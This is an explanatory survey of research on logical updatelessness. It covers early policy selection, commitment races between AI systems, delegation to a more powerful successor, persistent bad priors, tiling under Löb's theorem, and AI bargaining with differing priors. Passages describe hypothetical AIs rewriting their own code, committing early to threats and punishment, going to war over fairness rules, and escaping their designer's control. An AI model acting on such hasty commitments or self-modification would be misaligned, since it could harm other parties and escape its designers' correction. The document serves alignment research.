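Choosing early helps against a predictor weaker than the agent, as well as in muggings. Suppose the predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. The agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. If it does this before choosing a policy, it will see that the contents are fixed and take both the box and the visible sum. The predictor can learn to expect that, so it leaves the box empty. If the agent chooses early enough for the predictor to follow the choice, its best policy is to take only the closed box, and the predictor fills it.

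An agent may even learn too early that it exists. Demski imagines a creator who wants flowers planted and switches an agent on only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent wasn't built to value flowers and would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it can infer that it exists, it will choose to plant. But if it has already learned from its axioms or senses that it exists, it will see no benefit in planting, so it won't plant, and a careful creator won't switch it on.

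In each of these cases the result depends on f. With a slower f, the agent can treat easier facts as coins but takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier logical coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. When Christiano asked how the method differed from UDT2, Demski replied that the method is precisely defined and that f controls how updateless the agent is. He did not expect it to succeed on any problem where UDT2 fails.

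Richard Ngo later suggested adding another stage. The agent could use an even earlier set of prices, from day f(f(n)), to choose how to use the prices from day f(n), which would then determine how it uses the latest ones. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but also give more control to a very early and silly decision-maker. He thought the problem had no general solution. "Too early" means that the agent hasn't learned enough, and "too late" means that it has learned too much. To know which facts to learn before fixing its prior and which to leave until after, the agent must either have thought about them already or have been lucky with its prior.

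Soto's argument seems right about universal rules, but it leaves room for a rule that works well on the problems a particular agent is likely to meet. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. Demski said that an AI that is too updateless could give up control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much could miss out on valuable cooperation.

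Probably no choice of f can fix the agent's failure in the Troll Bridge problem, which Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments, but a deliberate crossing is safe. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. Based on its prices, it would then judge crossing to be bad, so it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would blow up. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to an explosion and never crosses on purpose.

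A slower f only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski was fairly sure of the result but had not checked the proof in detail. Christiano doubted it and suggested considering a trader with 90% of the initial money that wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as something is proved, that trader loses its money immediately. He agreed that the argument needed more checking.

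The procedure also fixes the policy permanently. A clever policy might look for better ones and imitate them, but nothing guarantees that it will. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow and still have no reason to replace itself. He thought this approach was unlikely to produce one.

### Racing to commit

Dai's reply to Garrabrant also considered several AI builders, each choosing a starting budget for its AI. Each builder would have an incentive to give its AI less time than would otherwise be best, because an AI that commits sooner is more likely to have others adapt to its commitments and less likely to learn of theirs and have to adapt.

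Suppose two AIs must divide $10, and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each can commit early to demanding $9, or think until it has worked out what the other will do. If only one commits early, the other finds out and settles for $1, since that is better than nothing. If both keep thinking, they agree on $5 each. If both commit early, both get nothing.

Let s be the chance that the other AI keeps thinking. Committing early earns 9s dollars on average, and thinking longer earns 5s + (1 − s), so committing early is better whenever s is above 20%. The two options are equally good for both AIs when each commits early 80% of the time. The negotiation then collapses 64% of the time, and each AI averages $1.80. If both thought longer, each would get $5.

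Daniel Kokotajlo named this kind of situation in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He is concerned with agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier malice produced their present options. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins.

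In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent is "first" if it fixes its policy before working out what its rival will do, so an AI could be built decades after its rival and still be first. Each agent learns about others on its own timeline, and when it chooses, it yields to whatever commitments it has already learned about. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so an agent that does so hastily makes all of them hastily.

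His main example is two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war.

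These rules can easily disagree. Suppose the AIs are dividing $10, but the first can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is $3.33 for the first and $6.67 for the second. If the first AI uses the Nash solution and the second uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, each asks only for what it considers fair but thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

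An obvious objection is that a clever AI would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the AI is under pressure to commit before it has had time to become wise about such things. The agents would all do better if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Commitments could also be more dangerous for AIs than for people, because an AI can bind itself by changing its code, and others may find it easier to verify that it has done so. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is big. He had resolved to be updateless himself a few years before writing the post, and by the time he wrote it he was glad that he couldn't commit to it.

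Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that only foolish agents would lose such races. If someone demands $6 of the $10 and he considers $5 fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 to the person making it, however early they committed to it. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability just under 5/9. Demanding more than $5 therefore gains nothing, and Yudkowsky still gets some money most of the time.

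But someone has to decide what is fair. A participant in the discussion pointed out that the other side can use the same trick on the idea of fairness itself, by punishing an agent according to how far its idea of fairness is from theirs. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's response into a general decision theory. He thought the real solution might be for everyone to race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

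Dai also recalled an argument from the 2009 discussions that could slow the race. If builders reason alike, a builder that gives its AI less time to think should expect the others to do the same. In the example above, the choice is then between $0 each and $5 each, so both should let their AIs think. Dai called this argument "really hairy" to rely on, because a builder would have to judge how closely the others' reasoning resembled its own.

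Other replies change what the agent thinks about. Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could keep running its inductor but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has a good theory of bargaining. That weakens Dai's dilemma, because an agent can learn how the digits of pi are distributed without learning what its rivals will demand. But the agent would have to recognise dangerous topics before exploring them, and traders in the inductor may explore them unprompted. Refusing to look at a rival is also a kind of commitment. If both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel, but each acts on what they believed beforehand.

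An agent can also leave its commitments partly open. It could promise to agree on a shared picture of the world with future bargaining partners and then divide the gains by some accepted rule, although it would still have to choose the rule. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that races to commit could push early AIs into fixing a policy before they have thought of some of the relevant possibilities. They let an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then reconsider its plan using the revised prior. One critic objected that the race would continue as long as agents could influence what others become aware of.

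Of these suggestions, being selective about topics looks the most useful for choosing a starting budget. The agent can spend more time on facts where noise is the main danger, without spending all of it on facts that would weaken its position. Nobody has shown how to tell these two kinds of facts apart reliably.

### A weak agent in charge of a strong one

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the difficulty as one of control. In robust delegation, a limited agent designs a more powerful one and tries to get it to do what the limited agent wants, but may not stay in control of it. Usually the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. Here both are the same agent at different times.

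For ordinary coins, the standard models avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows every logical fact from the start. The agent will observe more of the world later, but its reasoning will not improve. It can therefore list what to do for each observation, and its later versions can follow the list without thinking.

An agent that is still learning logic can't write that list, because it doesn't have room for an entry for every possible set of results and can't work out its best responses. It has to hand control to a complicated program that will understand things it doesn't. Garrabrant argues that this makes it hard to be updateless about logic. Reflective stability requires a single centre of control that is simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the powerful later agent must keep working on its behalf.

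Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already made part of this point with their *Vingean principle*, under which a theory of trust between agents must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. Demski and colleagues show how easily a proof can leave this out. They can prove in a few lines that an agent gains nothing by modifying itself if it chooses its entire policy in one step and its world rewards only outward behaviour. They find the result unsatisfying because the later agent makes no decisions of its own, so the earlier one never has to trust it.

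The early agent therefore has to judge its successor by general features of the program, such as how it weighs evidence and when it keeps its promises. Thinking longer would help the agent judge these features better. But some of that thinking would reveal facts it wanted not to know, and in a race the delay would give rivals more time to commit first.

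## What if the inherited prior is wrong?

No matter when an agent commits to a prior, some of its probabilities about mathematics will be wrong. An agent that updates can correct them as it learns more. An updateless agent uses new evidence to determine which branch of its policy to follow, but it never revises the probabilities it used to choose that policy, so a mistake in them can last forever.

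### One false conjecture

Suppose two agents give a probability of 0.9 to a false conjecture about the whole numbers. A competent mathematician would have given it 0.2. One agent is updateless, and the other updates on everything it learns. After ten days, both find a counterexample.

Every day, someone who hasn't heard about the counterexample offers each agent a $100 bet at even money and lets it pick the side. Both agents back the conjecture for ten days and lose $1,000. Then they find the counterexample, switch sides and win every time. The updateless agent does as well as the other because, by its prior, the best policy is to back the conjecture until it finds a counterexample and then bet against it.

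Once the agents have found the counterexample, Omega starts visiting too. Because the conjecture is false, Omega asks for $100. Had it been true, Omega would have paid $100 to any agent it predicted would hand over the money when asked. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80

per visit, so the updateless agent pays. The updating agent now gives the conjecture a probability of 0 and refuses.

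| Bets | Updateless agent | Updating agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 straight bets before the counterexample | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 100 straight bets after it | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| 100 counterfactual bets after it | −$10,000 | $0 |

The loss in the last row comes from the bad prior. An updateless agent that started with a prior of 0.2 would value paying at −$60 and refuse every time. With the 0.9 prior, the loss grows by $100 with every visit. Even a hundred payments without a reward give the agent no reason to change its policy, because the prior already predicts that result if the conjecture is false.

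This doesn't show that updating is always better. If 0.9 had been a reasonable estimate, paying would have been a good gamble that failed, and the updating agent would have given up $100 a visit if the conjecture had been true. The updateless agent can't tell from its losses whether its prior was bad or it was just unlucky.

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) accepts that consistent beliefs are a good standard for rational agents, and expects evidence to bring reasonable priors into agreement in practice. Wyeth objects to updatelessness because an updateless agent doesn't benefit from this correction. The problem is worst for logical beliefs, in Wyeth's view, since an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The strictest updateless agents would even honour commitments they would have made before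 they existed, knowing nothing about their universe.

Wyeth's alternative is Son of X, with evidential decision theory as X. That theory values an action by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had taken that action. If the agent has already found the counterexample when it first thinks about Omega, it won't commit to paying. But Wyeth concedes that an agent that could rewrite itself from the moment it was created would have many of the same problems. The agent might need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to rewrite itself, which may help. Wyeth also says there might be a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever, but does not have one.

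### Will realistic priors be good enough?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the conflict between straight and counterfactual bets arises for every fact an agent could learn. Using the fact helps with straight bets, while ignoring it helps with counterfactual ones.

If an agent could foresee exactly when it would need a fact, it could get the benefits of both learning and updatelessness. For example, if it knew that the trillionth digit of pi would be useful only for answering a quiz-show host, it could commit to calculating the digit for the host and forgetting it afterwards. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee where a fact will matter. It also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision will depend on what it has learned, unless the agent is already being updateless.

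Soto compares updatelessness to risky gambling. Someone who stakes everything on each even-money bet, with a 90% chance of winning each time, maximises their expected wealth but has a 65% chance of going broke within ten bets. An updateless agent similarly stakes a lot on its prior being right. Agents that update might therefore survive longer, but they might also lose most of their resources to others who exploit their flexibility. Soto thinks it is unclear which effect is stronger.

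Yudkowsky replied that this picture of agents afraid to learn didn't look like updatelessness to him. An updateless agent reacts to information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent harms itself to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but he was concerned about which facts they let their actions depend on. Only the prior can determine this, and agents with different priors will let their actions depend on different facts.

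In a later comment, Soto disagreed with a view he attributed to Yudkowsky, that superintelligences built in the real world will very likely have priors that lead to optimal behaviour. A prior can allow for the possibility that it is missing something, but he expects this to stop helping well before the agent knows enough to commit to anything forever. Greater intelligence may not help much either, because the other agents that a more intelligent agent has to deal with will also be more complicated. He puts the chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness below 50%.

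Yudkowsky's reply addresses the fear of information but not the false conjecture example, in which the agent knows the counterexample and pays anyway. Whether real agents will have priors with such mistakes depends on how people build and train them, and neither side offers much evidence about that.

### Revising the prior for new possibilities

Macé and colleagues' open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will drive straight no matter what. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive straight. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

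Alice now asks what probability c she *should* have given to a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it. Under this revised prior, always driving straight is worth −10c, and a policy of swerving if the predictor drives straight is worth −1. She therefore swerves if c is above 10%, for example if she considers both kinds of predictor equally likely. But if c is 5%, she keeps driving straight, even though she has just seen strong evidence that this predictor is crazy and an agent that updated on it would swerve.

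A proposition counts as new only if the agent had never considered it. Learning that a familiar proposition is true or false does not count, even if the result is surprising. When the agent considers a new proposition, it sets new probabilities over the larger set of propositions, and its new policy has to be consistent with what it has already done. Discovering a better *principle* for setting priors is a less settled case. Macé and colleagues leave it for future work but say that agents should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments after such a discovery. One of them later wrote that their original idea had included such revisions.

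So finding the counterexample does not let the agent with the false conjecture revise its prior, because it had always given a probability of 0.1 to the conjecture being false. Discovering that its method for estimating such probabilities was bad would let it revise the prior, but only if changes of principle count as grounds for revision.

Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal for setting the new probabilities, an agent that thinks of new possibilities should keep the ratios between its old probabilities the same. The conjecture would then stay nine times as likely as its negation, whatever else the agent thought of. Macé and colleagues mention philosophers who reject this as a general rule because a new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

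Open-mindedness also lets other agents manipulate Alice. If a normal predictor knows she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can drive straight to make her think of them. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising would make her exploitable, but she would then crash into predictors that really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer to follow the best policy and accept some exploitation, which seems right if crazy predictors are common enough.

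### Revising the prior for ordinary learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) goes further and considers letting ordinary learning change the prior as well. In Demski's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 over the same toss. A strictly updateless agent pays every time because, judged by its prior, each week's bet is as good as the first. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week, particularly if the coin is a digit of pi.

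He sketches a compromise in which the heads and tails cases bargain with each other. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask five times. Instead of maximising your expected money, you maximise the product of what you would have left in the two cases. Agreeing k times gives

($500 + $10,000k) × ($500 − $100k),

which is highest when k = 2. So you pay twice and then stop. Demski admits that this is hand-waving, and that it isn't obvious why a case that only loses money would agree to bargain at all.

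His main worry is that a prior broad enough to learn from will contain strange possibilities. For example, it might give a 50% chance to waking up in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update, including on Earth. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent that wakes up on Earth will refuse Omega because the lizards would reward that policy, even though it knows it will never meet them.

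One commenter pointed out that an updating agent can have similar trouble, for example if it believes in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but thought the lizards were harder to deal with. An updating agent would stop caring about them once it saw evidence that it was on Earth, but an updateless agent would not. Another commenter expected worlds that reward opposite behaviour to cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel.

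Demski proposes a condition called *eventual learning*. As in his policy selection procedure, the agent chooses at time t using the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), and f(t) must grow without limit. If f(t) is half of t, for example, the agent that found its counterexample on day 10 starts acting on it on day 20. By then it has lost about $1,000 to Omega, but it loses no more after that. Demski uses the condition to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

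The drawback is instability, because an agent that foresees Omega's visits will want to rewrite itself so that it keeps paying. Demski answers that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably also rewrite itself, out of ignorance. He adds that an AI's designers may be unsure which prior they endorse. If the AI will be able to work that out, they will want it to act on the answer.

A commenter objected that an updateless agent already acts on such answers. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. The best policy is to do the calculation and open the right envelope, or to open neither if there isn't time. An updateless agent will follow that policy without revising its prior.

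Demski agreed that this works for some priors. In his example, an AI gives equal probability to two hypotheses about what is valuable, rainbows or puppies, and will find out which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The best policy is to make whichever turns out to be valuable. But a hypothesis can also be what he calls a *nosy neighbour*, which assigns value to what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. If both hypotheses count the other case as much as their own, the expected values change:

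| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever is not | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the AI makes rainbows even after it learns that only puppies are valuable. The commenter's argument therefore works only if the prior gives little weight to nosy-neighbour hypotheses. Demski thinks that is hard to guarantee, because a broad prior includes hypotheses about arithmetic, and arithmetic contains simulations of other possible worlds.

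### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The agents discussed so far either cannot change their prior or revise it by some rule. A self-modifying agent also has to approve the rule its successor will use. Researchers say a design *tiles* if an agent with that design would choose to build a successor with the same design, which would then do the same.

Yudkowsky announced the first substantial work on this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). He and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that rely on proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent trusts a successor if it can prove the successor's conclusions will be true.

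Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It can't foresee every action the successor will consider, so it needs to prove a general claim in T:

for every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

By Löb's theorem, as in the Troll Bridge problem, if T proved this claim, it would also prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. So a sound agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one that uses a weaker theory, if T can prove that theory reliable. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so each generation loses some ability to reason. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this *Löbian obstacle* but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

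The obstacle arises only if the agent demands proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, and Demski and colleagues try to show this for updateless agents.

### When does an updateless agent approve its own kind?

Demski and colleagues' first theorem, mentioned in the previous section, covers an agent that chooses its whole policy in one step. The other three cover an agent that uses its prior to choose each action when the time comes. It picks the action a that maximises

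E(utility | my policy responds to observation o with a),

where E is the expected value under the prior. An agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it presses red. It would then want to rewrite itself into an agent that chooses both presses together.

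The second theorem assumes that this never happens. It requires that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good as the agent's own action when judged separately. It also assumes that the world rewards only outward behaviour. Under these assumptions, no act of self-modification looks better than every alternative. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

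The third theorem requires the agent to reason about its later decisions. It has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each act of self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force a further modification. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it and then taking the action anyway. |
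| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent knows only that its later action will belong to the best pair of present and later actions, it expects at least as much utility as from the best pair it could name. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair in which the present action is not a self-modification. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow the updateless rule, though it need not know which action the rule will pick. |

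The proof compares forcing a later action with leaving the later agent free to choose. Fairness implies that forcing the action is worth no more than the best pair of present and later actions. Faith implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to any process that finds that pair. The last two assumptions guarantee that the updateless rule is such a process, so the agent gains nothing by forcing the later action.

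The fourth theorem is a variation that uses simpler versions of faith and coordination. Its coordination assumption is that the agent never expects knowing one of its actions to change which other action is best.

A commenter on Demski's 2024 post had already doubted that updateless agents tile in general, citing Finnveden's argument in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build either a program that always keeps its dollar or an updateless agent. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build an updateless agent, and that if they both do, the two agents will almost certainly make the same choice.

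Alice's updateless agent would pay, because it would treat its own choice as evidence about Bob's agent and value paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice's choice of what to *build* gives her no evidence about what Bob's successor will do. To her, a successor that pays just wastes a dollar, so she builds one that keeps it. Alice is an evidential decision theorist, but the commenter argued that an updateless agent could reject an updateless successor for the same reason, since the successor's choices may be linked to things that the original agent's choices are not.

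Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, and that one could exclude this case by assuming that an action is linked to the same things as the earlier self-modification that would enforce it. The fairness assumption in the third theorem excludes it. If Alice's updateless agent chose to keep its dollar, that would be evidence that Bob's agent would too, but if Alice built a program that had to keep the dollar, that would not be, so she values the two differently.

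The commenter called this a big assumption. Someone who programs an AI today probably reasons like other people, while the AI might make the same decision a thousand years later on a Jupiter-sized computer and reason like other superintelligences. Demski said he would be content with a weaker result, in which an updateless agent stops tiling in such cases but still chooses its successor sensibly. That is a reasonable standard, but it still needs a definition of "sensibly."

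*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the faith assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its future best choice by up to ε. A self-modification can then look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. The paper argues that learning makes the average error approach zero. But the average can approach zero even if errors continue forever, for example on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a single error is enough to make an agent rewrite itself permanently. The paper removes the remaining assumptions about how the agent's choices affect one another by requiring the agent to explore, which can itself be dangerous.

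### What tiling means for the prior

All four of Demski and colleagues' theorems use one fixed prior to evaluate the later agent, and they hold whatever that prior is. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to the false conjecture can satisfy every assumption. If it could build a successor that refuses to pay Omega after finding a counterexample, it would decide not to, because it would expect that successor to do $80 a visit worse than one that pays. So an agent with a bad prior can tile, and it will see no reason to fix the problem.

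In these theorems, the agent changes how it responds to particular observations but not the prior it uses to judge those changes, so the theorems don't directly compare keeping a prior with revising it. Macé and colleagues give three reasons an open-minded agent might want to stop being so. Staying open may take more computation, it may lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent does not now endorse, or other agents may respond better to a fixed policy that they can predict more easily. A designer who wants an agent's successors to keep correcting their prior has to build in a rule for doing so from the start. The agent will keep that rule only if, judging by its first prior, it expects the benefits of the corrections to outweigh their drawbacks.

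## Do separate AI systems need the same logical prior to make deals?

An agent and its successor can start from the same prior, but two AI systems with different makers may have different priors, and neither can choose the probabilities the other assigns to a digit of pi that nobody has computed. In his 2012 post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai asked how such systems should bargain.

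### The paperclip and staple bargain

One AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many staples as possible. Omega uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them will control the universe and what that universe can produce.

| Digit | Who gets control | What the universe can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
| Even | staple maximizer | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

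The winner always gets a universe that suits the loser's product much better. Suppose neither AI has computed the digit and both consider odd and even equally likely. If each keeps whatever it wins, the paperclip maximizer expects ½ × 10^10 paperclips. If each promises to hand control to the loser, the paperclip maximizer expects ½ × 10^20, ten billion times as many. The staple maximizer gains just as much in staples, so both would agree to the swap.

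In Dai's story the digit is odd, and the paperclip maximizer has checked it. The staple maximizer then asks for control, because both would have agreed to this beforehand. But the paperclip maximizer would now lose all its paperclips by handing over control, and the staple maximizer has nothing to give in return, because there is no universe in which the digit is even. This is the logical coin mugging again, except that the other branch contains a second agent with its own aims.

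Dai didn't say who was right. If the staple maximizer is right, he asked, should you also honour the deals you would have made before you knew the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2? If it is wrong, was it also a mistake to agree before knowing the digit?

Nesov first argued that the paperclip maximizer should keep everything, for the same reason he gave for refusing in the mugging. He later noticed that two AIs face a full Prisoner's Dilemma if neither knows which of them has won. He wondered whether four agents should decide together: the actual winner and loser, and the impossible winner and loser who would exist if the digit were even. They would use only what all four know, which excludes the digit's value.

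One reader of the post would hand over control only if they were sure that the staple maximizer would do the same if their positions were reversed. If the two AIs used the same decision algorithm, the staple maximizer wouldn't need to ask. This condition concerns how the AIs decide, and two AIs could meet it while assigning different probabilities to the digit.

### How far apart can the priors be?

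The effect of the priors is easier to see if we replace 10^20 with 15 and 10^10 with 10. We also assume that both AIs will keep their promises and that each values its product in proportion to the quantity. Let p be the paperclip maximizer's probability that the digit is odd, and q the staple maximizer's.

Without a deal, the paperclip maximizer gets 10 paperclips if the digit is odd. With the swap, it gets 15 if the digit is even. It therefore accepts when

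15(1 − p) > 10p, or p < 0.6.

The staple maximizer gets 10 staples without a deal if the digit is even, and 15 with the swap if it is odd. It accepts when

15q > 10(1 − q), or q > 0.4.

| p | q | Paperclips expected: keep / swap | Staples expected: keep / swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 / 7.5 | 5 / 7.5 | both accept |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 / 10.5 | 3 / 10.5 | both accept |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 / 4.5 | 3 / 10.5 | paperclip maximizer refuses |
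| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 / 4.5 | 7 / 4.5 | both refuse |

A shared prior is neither necessary nor sufficient for the swap. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, each AI expects to lose control, so the deal is more attractive than at even odds. If p and q are both 0.7, both AIs expect the paperclip maximizer to win, so the paperclip maximizer would give up too much by swapping.

An uneven swap can rescue the shared 0.7 if the winner can divide the universe. Suppose the staple maximizer hands over everything if the digit is even, but the paperclip maximizer hands over only half if it is odd. The paperclip maximizer then expects 8 paperclips instead of 7, and the staple maximizer expects 5.25 staples instead of 3. In general, some swap of this kind benefits both whenever

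p/(1 − p) < 2.25 × q/(1 − q).

Any shared prior short of certainty satisfies this condition, as do many pairs of different priors. No such swap works if the paperclip maximizer's odds on an odd digit are at least 2.25 times the staple maximizer's, as when p = 0.7 and q = 0.5. With Dai's original quantities, the paperclip maximizer would accept even the full swap unless p were above about 0.9999999999.

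Risk-averse parties can also make a deal while disagreeing about the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, one of which will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. If both value each tenfold increase in resources equally, an even chance of winning is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give them 5,000 each. Each side prefers the equal split unless it puts its chance of winning above about 92%. Two powers that were each 90% sure of winning would therefore both accept the split, although at least one of them must be badly wrong.

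In the same essay's mathematical example, Ava's research depends on an unproven conjecture being true, and Ben's on its being false. They can insure each other by agreeing that whoever's work holds up will pay the other. Neither has to think the other's probability for the conjecture is wrong, but they have to agree before anyone settles it.

Different priors cause more trouble when an AI can profit from misstating its own. Suppose both AIs in the bargain think the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, but the paperclip maximizer claims the probability of odd is 0.65. If that were true, it would refuse the full swap but would agree to give up three quarters of the universe if the digit is odd in return for everything if it is even. The staple maximizer accepts this offer because it still expects 5.625 staples instead of 5. The paperclip maximizer actually expects 8.75 paperclips, up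 from the 7.5 it would get from the honest swap. If it had claimed 0.7, no swap would have appeared to benefit both AIs.

An AI's maker could get the same advantage by actually giving it the biased prior. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats each developer's choice of which agent to deploy as a move in a game. Clifton wants the outcome to be good by a standard the developers accept, and he wants no developer to gain by switching to another design. A shared prior of one half fails the second condition here, because a developer can gain by switching to a biased prior as long as the other side keeps its honest prior and still bargains.

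### One agent for two principals

The two AIs might instead hand their resources to a single agent that acts for both. That agent could use the average of their priors, but Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a case in which both AIs would refuse. They find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which is worth 2 units of utility elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 units to each AI. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its own guess, which is more than 2, so it tries. The merged agent would give each guess a probability of only 0.45 and expect 1.35 units from a try, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and therefore refuse to merge.

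Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, worked out what a joint agent should do instead. The people or systems it serves are its *principals*. Its policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a policy for two principals is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always picks an action that maximises

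w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂).

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first principal's prior, given the agent's actions, and E₁(U₁) is the utility that this principal would now expect from the action. The agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to the principal who predicted the observations better.

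An example in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why the weights have to change. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from splitting it. With equal starting weights, the formula gives this policy. After the robot sees red, giving Alice the cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. A robot with fixed weights would ignore the colour, unless two divisions happened to tie, and no set of fixed weights can give both principals 27.

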